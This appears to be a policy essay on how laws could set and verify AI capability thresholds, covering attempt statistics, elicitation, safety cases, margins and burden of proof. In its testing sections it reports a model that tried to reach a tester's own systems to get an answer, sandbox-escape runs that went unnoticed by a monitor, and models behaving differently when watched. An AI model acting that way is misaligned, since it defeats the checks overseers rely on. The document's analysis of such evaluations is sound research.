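For many dangers, the right measure is somewhere between the best attempt and the typical attempt, because a failure stops the system only if somebody notices it. Suppose a system keeps trying to break into something until it succeeds or people catch a failed attempt and shut it down permanently. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and people catch each failure with probability *d*, the system eventually succeeds with probability *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

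| Chance that people catch a failure | System succeeds on 1% of attempts | On 10% | On 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Certain to succeed eventually | Certain | Certain |
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 100% | 1% | 10% | 50% |

If nobody is watching, a system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is eventually as dangerous as one that succeeds half the time. If people catch every failure, only a system's success rate on a single attempt matters. Better monitoring can therefore make an unreliable system much safer without changing the model.

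For misuse, an AI's best attempt often matters more than its typical one, because a criminal can test an attack on a private copy of a program as often as necessary and see at once whether it works. GPT-6 Astra's attack on a browser is an example, since its 64 copies could fail repeatedly in private. The same applies to fraudulent emails, because an ignored message has almost no consequence for the sender. But typical performance matters more when the criminal uses the attack against a guarded network, where a clumsy attempt may alert the defenders.

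In biology, the right measure depends on who is using the model. A novice who follows bad advice may lose weeks of laboratory work without knowing which step went wrong, so the quality of a typical answer matters most. A skilled team that can test thirty of a model's designs in the laboratory needs only one of them to work. A law could reasonably measure a model's reliable performance for novices and its peak performance for experts.

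Whether loss of control requires reliable capability depends partly on how quickly people notice failures. A system that has to deceive its overseers, copy itself and obtain money over hundreds of steps could fail at any of them, and people would stop it once they noticed. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, however, the agents could fail without consequence for nearly two weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach. The number of copies also matters, because a thousand agents make many more attempts than one. A drafter who assumes good monitoring can set the threshold by what a system does reliably, but one who doubts it should use the system's best performance.

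In ordinary work, an agent's usefulness depends heavily on how long its results take to check. Suppose an agent completes a three-hour task 46% of the time, and a person reviews every result and redoes the failures from scratch. If a review takes half an hour, the person spends 2.1 hours per task on average and saves almost a third of the time. If it takes an hour and a half, the agent makes the work slower. An employer who cannot check the work at all needs an agent that is nearly always right, which may be why Hong found none that met Epoch AI's standard. A law meant to protect jobs would therefore base its threshold mostly on reliable performance.

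### Experts make mistakes too

Requiring reliability can hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. About four-fifths of the experts in OpenAI's virology test scored 31% or less. A rule that required 90% accuracy to count as expert would exclude almost every virologist.

METR made a similar choice for its horizons by using human times only from successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful times suggest. That would raise Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to between 15 and 18. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every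 version of the analysis, so METR's chart is better evidence of the pace of progress than of whether a model has passed a limit of, say, eight hours.

Testers should also treat humans and models alike. *TasteVal* used the best of at least two human attempts as its baseline, and comparing that with a model's average attempt would be unfair. Equal numbers of attempts can also be unfair. Suppose an expert succeeds 70% of the time and a model 60%, and ten of the model's attempts cost the same as one of the expert's. The expert is better on any single attempt, but if the model's attempts are independent and a good check can identify a success, at least one of the ten will succeed more than 99.9% of the time. Someone who wants the result would choose the model, so a comparison at equal cost is usually a better measure of the danger.

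### What the existing texts imply

Few of the proposals specify a success rate. Yudkowsky's "weakly superhuman" system beats every human most of the time, and Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to win reliably. ControlAI's draft asks what a system "can" do, which suggests that one success would be enough. Sanders and Casar's summary refers to human "performance and capabilities", so a prosecutor could cite "capabilities" to argue that one success is enough, and a defense lawyer could cite "performance" to argue that the system must succeed reliably. A US court that resolved this ambiguity in the defendant's favor would require reliable performance.

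The companies, too, mostly ask what a model can do. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for hacking largely because of successful attacks, without requiring any particular success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that "can carry out" well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. A system that fails most of these tasks could meet it, and a law that copied the wording would cover that system too.

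Anthropic's threshold for AI research measures the overall pace of progress, which already reflects time lost to failed experiments, so it avoids the choice between best and typical attempts. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

A statute aimed at a single dangerous skill could specify the budget, the number of attempts and how success is checked. For attacks on software, it might cover any model that produces a working exploit at least once in 30 attempts on a private copy of the software. For agents that operate without supervision, the threshold might depend on how often the agent completes a long task without an error that its monitors would catch. The same model could meet the first threshold and fall well short of the second.

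## Whether tests can show that a system is below the line

If a law banned any model able to produce a working exploit at least once in 30 private attempts, developers would want to report 30 failures. One working exploit would prove that the model can write exploits, but 30 failures could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to bring it out.

Testers do have to check successes, since some are spurious. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. If it had got in and copied an answer, the scoring software might have recorded a solved task. The setup error would also have produced a false negative for any skilled model that followed the rules, which would have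 looked like an ordinary low score.

### Weak set-ups and refusals

Bringing out a model's full ability is called "elicitation". Testers write better prompts, connect the model to software tools, let several copies cooperate, or train the model a little further on the skill in question. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI ability, says that a claim about a model that omits these details "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior and has observed that models often fail a task without tools but succeed with a better set-up.

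The gap between a system's test results and its actual abilities can be large. GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles rose from middling to nearly perfect with a different software connection. Under its default settings, Astra completes almost no requests to demonstrate an exploit, so a regulator who tested only those settings would have concluded that it could hardly hack at all.

Refusals distort scores even when testers turn the safeguards off. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's recent work, describes an experiment in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, while a monitor watched. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried. Its safeguards were off, yet it refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in every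 sandbox, a tester who counted refusals as failures would have reported an escape rate of about 16% for the weakest one, close to the figure of under 15% for earlier models.

AISI left the refusals out, which is sensible in a test of ability because someone who steals a model may be able to train it not to refuse. But the 45% could be too high if the model tended to refuse the harder runs, or too low if it tended to refuse the easier ones. In biology, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which is more cautious but will sometimes overstate what a model can do.

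Elicitation also has to match the effort a real attacker would make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades one developer's promise to train its model further on the skill under test, connect it to whatever tools help most, and scale the effort to the resources of the people who might misuse it. The reviewers gave the promise 75%, partly because the developer did not specify what resources it assumes those people have. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a model's failure on the test suggests that a criminal gang couldn't draw out the skill, or only that a student with few resources couldn't.

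Testers usually work to a deadline. METR first runs a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose the supporting software and fix spurious failures, then runs it on a larger, separate set. This takes at least one to two weeks, but a group that had stolen the model could keep trying to get better performance from it for years.

More tools don't always produce a higher score. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, with and without web access. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, solved 26 without the web but 21 with it, largely because of a sign error early in a chain of linked problems. Claude Opus 5.5 failed one problem with the web only because it kept hitting an output-length limit, and solved it without the web. Each agent ran once per condition, so chance explains some of these differences. Testers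 looking for the upper limit of a model's ability should still try several set-ups and keep the best result.

Reading a model's written reasoning often reveals why it failed, but this check is becoming less useful. 凤凰网科技 reports that Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report, finds that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. According to 凤凰网科技, the research summarized in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found something close to this, with models sometimes changing their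 performance depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

### Tests that run out of range

A test can only measure ability between its easiest and hardest tasks. If a model solves nearly all of them, testers learn that its ability is at least near the top of that range, but not how far above it. They can't use that test to show that the model is below a line set higher than the range.

METR's time horizons rate a model by the length of the tasks it completes. In 2026, METR described its result for Claude Mythos Preview as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". Only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's estimates had already become less certain for weaker models. If a law drew its line at a horizon of 24 hours, at 50% success, these tasks might not show whether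 a model was below it.

| Model | METR's estimate | 95% confidence interval | Does the interval stay below 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | Yes, narrowly |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | No |

The best estimate for Opus 4.6 is half the legal limit, but the test can't show that the model is below the limit. The true figure was unclear even for Opus 4.5. In January, one of the measure's main developers wrote for METR (2026) that they had no idea whether it was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

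The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite later that month, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of the models had changed. The choice of curve matters too. METR found in March that reasonable alternatives to its usual curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A company near a legal line would have an incentive to argue for the curve that favored it.

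The 16-hour limit applies only to METR's older suite, without the longer tasks it added in November, but the title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues still says that the abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks are slow to build, because a person has to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the human times for the longest tasks in the older suite were often estimated instead of measured. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on open-ended work in the new suite, such as scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks extend a test's range, but software can't mark them, and people who disagree about the answers may disagree about whether the model failed.

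General knowledge tests have also quickly become less useful. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, appeared in early 2025, when the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though that model could use tools, which probably explains part of the rise. A developer who cited the exam in early 2025 to show that AI was far below expert level would have been right about the models of the time, but the claim would have been badly out of date within two years.

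### What thirty failures can rule out

Even a well-designed test with perfect elicitation can miss an ability because the testers stopped too soon. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that *n* failures leave plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

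*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, testers can reasonably rule out a success rate above 9.5%, because a model with a higher rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. They can't rule out lower rates. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would fail all 30 attempts 74% of the time (0.99³⁰).

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance that a model with a 1% rate shows nothing | Chance that a model with a 10% rate shows nothing |
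|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 94% | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% | 4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | Effectively none |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Effectively none | Effectively none |

For all but the smallest tests, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a handy approximation. METR runs a model six times on each task, which suits its purpose of estimating an average over many tasks but would rule out very little about any one of them.

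Some of the most reassuring evidence about current models comes from small samples. Astra, for example, solved none of Irregular's seven hardest hacking challenges. If those seven were a random sample of similar targets, and each result were certain, Astra could still break into as many as 35% of such targets.

The gap matters most when an attacker can try more often than the testers did. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will probably pass the 30-attempt test, but a criminal who runs it a thousand times on a private copy of the target has a 99.996% chance of at least one success. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring the highest plausible rate down to 0.1%, and at that rate a thousand attempts would still have a 63% chance of at least one success.

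For short tasks, this many attempts is affordable. Astra's physics problems cost an average of $2.33 each, so 3,000 attempts at that price would cost about $7,000. Long tasks are harder to repeat this many times. Astra's first working attack on a browser took 29 hours, and 3,000 such attempts would take almost ten years if testers ran them one after another. Running them in parallel would take less time but use the same amount of computing power.

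Testing each stage of a long task separately can reveal ability that full attempts miss. If a model completes each of an attack's five stages half the time, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time, and 30 full attempts would have a 39% chance of producing no successes. Thirty attempts at each stage would almost certainly show success rates near 50%, which testers could multiply to estimate the rate for the whole attack. The estimate would be wrong if mistakes at one stage made later ones harder, or if the testers had overlooked a shortcut that skips a stage.

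This arithmetic applies only to the kind of attempt the testers made. Thirty failed attempts to hack one web browser reveal little about whether the model could hack email servers, and failures with last year's hacking tools don't show what it could do with better ones.

### When the answer key is wrong

TheoPhysEval also shows what can go wrong when a model is as good as the people who write the test. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 problems from specialists in fields from fluid flow to quantum gravity. They chose problems whose answers are easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day. With web access, Astra got 49 right.

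Astra's score was lower at first because the team marked several more of its answers wrong. The team then looked more closely and consulted the experts who had supplied the problems. The experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. Astra still missed one problem, which involves some wordplay and which no other model solved either. An automated check later found two more problems whose wording allowed different conventions, so the team accepted either answer.

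If the experts had made five mistakes in the answer key and nobody had checked, Astra would have scored 88% instead of 98%, and a law that set expert level at 90% would have wrongly placed it below the line. Such errors nearly always lower a model's score, because a wrong answer would hardly ever match a wrong key by chance when the answers are long decimal numbers. They are also easy to miss in a weaker model's results. An examiner has no particular reason to suspect the key when a model fails half the problems, but can quickly check each failure when it fails only a handful.

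Testers can avoid the problem when the answer doesn't depend on an expert's calculation. A computer can confirm that an exploit works, and OpenAI's biology tests take their answers from unpublished laboratory results. But laboratory measurements also contain errors, and many dangerous skills, such as planning and persuasion, have neither kind of check.

Faulty questions do the most damage when a law requires very high reliability. METR estimated in its January note that measuring the tasks a model completes 99% of the time would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. This agrees with the arithmetic above, since 300 successes without a failure leave a true failure rate of up to 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model could score at most 98%. Its measured 99% horizon would be zero, and a ban limited to systems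 that reach 99% reliability would never apply to any system.

### Arguing that a model is unable

A developer usually has to combine many test results into one argument to show that its model is below a dangerous level. Engineers in older industries call such an argument a safety case, and Aguirre's licensing scheme would require one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases for AI will rely on inability, the claim that a system is safe because it crosses none of a set of capability thresholds.

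*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI (then the AI Safety Institute), sets out how to build a safety case for a model's hacking abilities. The developer starts with the claim that its model can't do anything that poses an unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The developer then lists the ways the model could contribute to serious harm, chooses test tasks that stand in for each one, sets the test conditions, and connects the results to the main claim.

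The argument that a system is below the line depends mostly on the stand-in tasks. It assumes that a model able to cause the harm could also do the task, so a model that fails the task can't cause the harm. This works only if the task is no harder than causing the harm and needs no skill that causing the harm does not. For example, if the test requires a model to navigate an unfamiliar graphical program, but a real attacker would use only typed commands, a failure may show only that the model handles screens badly.

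A company whose agent can program as well as a professional engineer might want to show that the agent can't help a small gang break into a hospital's network.

| Part of the case | What the company would claim | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Routes to harm | It has considered every serious way the agent could help the gang | The gang uses the agent to write convincing emails to hospital staff, and the company considered only attacks on software |
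| Stand-in tasks | An agent able to help could break into a practice network | The practice network is better defended than the hospital's |
| Test conditions | The agent had tools and attempts at least as good as the gang's | The gang makes a thousand attempts, or better software comes out next year |
| Results | The agent really failed | It refused, ran out of time, or gave a right answer that the key marked wrong |

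The whole case holds only if all four claims are true. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the case has about an 81% chance of holding. The real chance might be higher or lower, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that a list of routes to harm is complete.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* considers inability arguments relatively well established but doubts that they will remain the main kind. If AI keeps improving, systems will eventually cross the thresholds, and developers will have to argue instead that the dangerous abilities will not cause unacceptable harm. They could, for example, make a control argument, which relies on the safeguards around a system. The companies' frameworks already allow this change, and OpenAI made it when it released Astra. A ban at a capability line would not allow it, because good safeguards would be no defense.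 Every developer near the line would therefore depend on inability arguments, which get weaker as models approach it.

### Far below the line, for a limited time

Tests can support a limited claim that a model lacks an ability. The best evidence is that the model fails at tasks much easier than the one the law covers, even when testers try hard to make it succeed. A model that can't find a known flaw in a small program after hundreds of attempts, with good tools and further training, is very unlikely to break into a hardened operating system. The easier task must test the same skill, because a model can be much better at one skill than another. METR's January note reports that time horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Failure at a two-minute on-screen task would therefore be weak evidence about whether a model could do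 hours of programming.

A claim that a system is below the line has to include the conditions of the test. With web access, GLM solved 42% of the physics problems, so it appears to be well short of a world expert when it works alone. Chandra and colleagues believe that feedback from a researcher would substantially improve even the weakest agents' accuracy. The finding that GLM is below expert level may therefore not hold when a physicist uses it as an assistant, and a misuse law is mostly concerned with people who work that way.

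A claim that a system is below the line also needs an expiry date. A tested model can gain ability when outsiders write better software for it, and its successor may be much stronger. In METR's enlarged suite, horizons have doubled about every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, a developer whose best model has a horizon one-eighth of the legal limit would reach the limit in about nine months. Such forecasts can easily be too slow. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought her forecasts for software skills were much too conservative.

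How hard it is to prove a system legal also depends on whether the ban requires broad ability or a single dangerous skill. If a ban covers only systems that outperform all humans at essentially everything, a developer needs to show only that its model falls clearly short on a substantial share of tasks. Astra failed to match professionals on about four in five freelance projects, which is good evidence of that, even if better tools would have raised its score somewhat. If one dangerous skill triggers the ban, the developer must show that the model lacks that skill, however poor the model is at everything else.

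Even the developer may not know whether a system close to the line is below it. In early August, OpenAI had its own security experts and complete access to Astra, but its tests still could not show whether the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

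## How much margin to leave, and who must prove what

OpenAI had to decide what to do with Astra before its tests were conclusive. Any law with a capability line will put officials in the same position. They could leave a dangerous system legal (a false negative), and people would suffer whatever harm it does, or they could ban a harmless one (a false positive), and people would lose the medicines, software and income it would have produced.

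A simple rule weighs the two mistakes against each other. Prohibit a system when

*p* × *L* > *B*

A ban is justified once *p* exceeds *B*/*L*, where *p* is the probability that the system is above the danger level, *L* is the expected loss if it is, and *B* is the benefit given up by banning it.

### The same evidence and different lines

Suppose testers measure a system at half the danger level, and true ability lies within a factor of two of the measurement about two-thirds of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a scale of doublings, the chance that the system is above the danger level is about 16%. Suppose also that a ban would cost $20 billion in lost benefits. An official who expects a dangerous system to do $100 billion of damage calculates an expected loss of $16 billion and allows the system. A colleague who accepts the same test results but expects $1 trillion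 of damage calculates an expected loss of $160 billion and bans it. More testing would settle their disagreement only if it moved the probability below 2%, where both would allow the system, or above 20%, where both would ban it.

With the same measurement error, each estimate of the loss implies its own line.

| Loss compared with benefit | Ban when the probability exceeds | Where the line falls, as a share of the danger level |
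|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 100% |
| 10 times | 10% | 41% |
| 100 times | 1% | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% | 4% |

The lower rows are optimistic, because a test with weak tools or many refusals can miss by far more than a factor of two. The rule also fails for people who regard extinction as an unlimited loss, because any probability above zero would then justify a ban, even on a spelling checker. These people still have to argue about how likely the danger is.

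A ban that lasts only until a developer can show that its system is safe forgoes less than a permanent one, so *B* is smaller. *L* is also smaller if somebody else would build the same system anyway. If a ban would prevent only half the expected harm, for example, only half the loss belongs in the calculation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

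For misuse, researchers have tried to estimate the loss directly. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attacks per year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm a success does, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. For hacking, the result depends heavily on the estimate of current losses. They estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, which they treat as a lower bound. A model that raised attacks by 10% and changed nothing else would add $50 billion of harm a year if current losses are $500 billion, but less than $2 billion if they are $16.6 billion.

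The team also multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public online service, lower for vetted customers, and possibly higher for weights that anyone can download. The same model could therefore be legal to provide to a bank's security staff but illegal to offer as a download. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biology.

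### Turning delay and error into a margin

Errors are only one reason to put the legal line below the danger level. AI also improves while officials act. Suppose a regulator tests a company's best model and needs eight months to bring a prohibition into force, during which the company keeps working. If measured ability doubles every four months, it will double twice, so a model at a quarter of the danger level today will have a successor at the danger level when the ban takes effect. The line must therefore sit at a quarter. If the test might also understate ability by a factor of two, the line must sit at an eighth. In general,

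line = danger level ÷ (*e* × 2^(*t*/*T*))

where *e* is the measurement error, *t* the delay and *T* the doubling time. The formula needs a measure on which "twice the ability" means something, such as the length of task a model can complete.

Doubling times are hard to estimate. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace.

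| Doubling time | Growth in eight months | Line with no measurement error | Line with a twofold error | Line with a twofold error and a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 2× | 50% | 25% | 46% |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 3.3× | 31% | 15% | 43% |
| 4 months (the example) | 4× | 25% | 12.5% | 42% |
| 89 days (METR's enlarged suite) | 6.6× | 15% | 7.5% | 39% |

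A regulator who trusted the November figure would have set the line at 25% of the danger level, and three months later would have needed to lower it to 15%. With a one-month delay, the choice of doubling time hardly matters. In the four-month example, a government that could act within a month could set the line more than three times as high.

Few developers explain how they choose their margins. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the usual practice as setting a buffer in months or in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) assumes that a developer needs one month to react and calls this figure arbitrary. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before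 using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If ability doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in 14 days, so the wait gives testers time to examine the model but adds very little margin.

### Mythos and the size of a jump

The formula assumes steady growth, but a single model can jump ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack, and compared the results with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

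The review also explains why some observers had seen no jump. On several tests, scores were close to the maximum, which hid the difference between the two models. Other tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview from partway through its development, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. A regulator who had tested that version and set a line slightly above it would have cleared a model that went on to cross the line before its release.

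It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to the companies searching for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

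If seven months of progress at a four-month doubling time means a 3.4-fold gain, leaving room for a jump of that size moves the line from an eighth of the danger level to about a twenty-seventh. That conversion is rough, because Epoch's index doesn't measure ability in doublings. Multiplying the allowances also assumes that the worst test error and the worst jump happen together. If they are independent and about equally unlikely, their allowances can be combined the way engineers combine tolerances, by measuring each in doublings and taking the square root of the sum of their squares. That puts the line at about a sixteenth of the danger level.

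### The developer, the regulator or the court

When tests are inconclusive, whether a system is legal depends on who must prove what. A system with a 16% chance of being above the danger level is illegal if its developer must show that the chance is under 1%, but legal if a regulator must show that it is over 50%. No prosecutor could convict anyone for building it, because criminal guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt.

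| Who must prove it | What they must show | Outcome on what OpenAI knew about Astra on August 7 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, to an approving body | Risk is below a set limit | Work stops | Nobody may be able to make the case for a much stronger model |
| Regulator | The system is probably over the line | Work continues while the regulator gathers evidence | The company holds most of the evidence |
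| Prosecutor, in court | The system is over the line beyond reasonable doubt | No conviction | Comes after the system exists |

Aguirre's licensing scheme takes the first route, through an approved safety case. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends that choice with an argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent from the International Court of Justice's refusal to continue New Zealand's Nuclear Tests case. He reasoned that where damage might be irreversible, the party causing the threat should carry the burden of proof because it holds most of the information. That is a good reason to make AI companies run the tests and hand over the results, but they may not know the answer themselves, as OpenAI's three weeks of uncertainty about Astra showed.

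Other licensing proposals could work as bans, as Aguirre's top tier would. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that technical teams make a safety case to the project's board before passing each threshold on a list. It also concedes that nobody can yet build a full case for models significantly more advanced than those available at the time, so a strict board would have to refuse all such models.

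An approving body would also have to keep checking that developers follow their approved cases and that nobody is building AI outside the system, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes. A case covers only the uses it describes, so a company with approval to use a model for AI development could not put it in charge of a drug company, even if that would be profitable.

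The routes can be combined. If the offense is building an advanced system without approval, a prosecutor has to prove only that the approval is missing, which is much easier than proving what the system can do. ControlAI's British draft goes partway by presuming a substantial risk of superintelligence from a material improvement in a listed skill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes an earlier Senate draft that paired a power to block models with a duty of care, which normally leaves a court to decide afterward whether a company was careful enough.

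A statute can also move the burden away from developers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. In his November essay, Amodei asks for more, including evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access. Those evaluators would reduce the regulator's disadvantage and shorten the delay between test and enforcement, so a law would need less margin.

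OpenAI has proposed putting the burden of proof on developers. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The company suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It does not say where the first limit should fall, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes concluded that the proposal amounts to "no limits" (Downes 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). That is a little harsh on a first proposal, but MIRI's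 objection to relying on prediction scores would apply to a legal line based on perplexity.

### The panel that would have recognized AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed on how to decide whether a threshold of this kind had been met, because a great deal of money depended on it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end, at least in part, when OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's public definition of AGI was too loose for a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a press report that a 2023 agreement instead counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but a mediocre product could earn that much if it were popular.

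Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare AGI under its agreement with Microsoft, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*. Under the new agreement announced that month, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods if those had not already expired in 2030. OpenAI named no panelists and gave no test for AGI in the announcement.

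In February 2026 the two companies said the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap, and mentioned neither AGI nor the panel. Willison, The Verge and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent research firm, all concluded that the clause was dead. The announcement doesn't say so outright, but no payment it describes now depends on the panel.

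The panel could act only after OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a weakness that would matter more in a ban. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it, whereas a company facing prohibition would have a strong reason to keep quiet. A panel ruling on a legal threshold would need the power to open a case without the developer's consent. The two companies also eventually chose fixed dates and a capped sum over an expert verdict, although they had far more money to spend on a workable test than most regulators do.

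### The case against wide margins

If capability doubles every four months, a threshold at an eighth of the danger level stops a developer twelve months earlier than a threshold at the danger level. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic recently postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, a delay Amodei called "very substantial". Anthropic's lost sales are a poor measure of the public's loss, since customers can buy from a rival. But if every developer had to stop for a year, patients would wait longer for any treatment that the next models would have helped to find.

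A wide margin can also make a law unenforceable. Suppose a legislature thought that danger began with AI that could complete tasks taking a skilled worker a month, about 160 hours, with a 50% success rate. If it set the limit at an eighth of that, the limit would be 20 hours. If Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours, at the same success rate, the law would ban a product already on general sale. Officials would have to withdraw it or ignore their own rule, and companies would press for exemptions until little of the rule remained.

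False alarms make the next warning harder to believe. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, officials in several countries met with banks to assess the risk, and the White House considered new rules on releasing models. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some security specialists thought the response had been overblown. Their evidence was weak because Anthropic had restricted access to the model, and Epoch later confirmed a real jump in capability. But such criticism makes later warnings harder to believe even when it is wrong.

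Some of these drawbacks come from using a single threshold for everything. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises setting thresholds at the level of "substantial" harm to leave room before "severe" harm, with extra caution for models whose weights anyone can download. Google adds lower "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model before it can reach a dangerous level, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes the company for never defining the size of this buffer.

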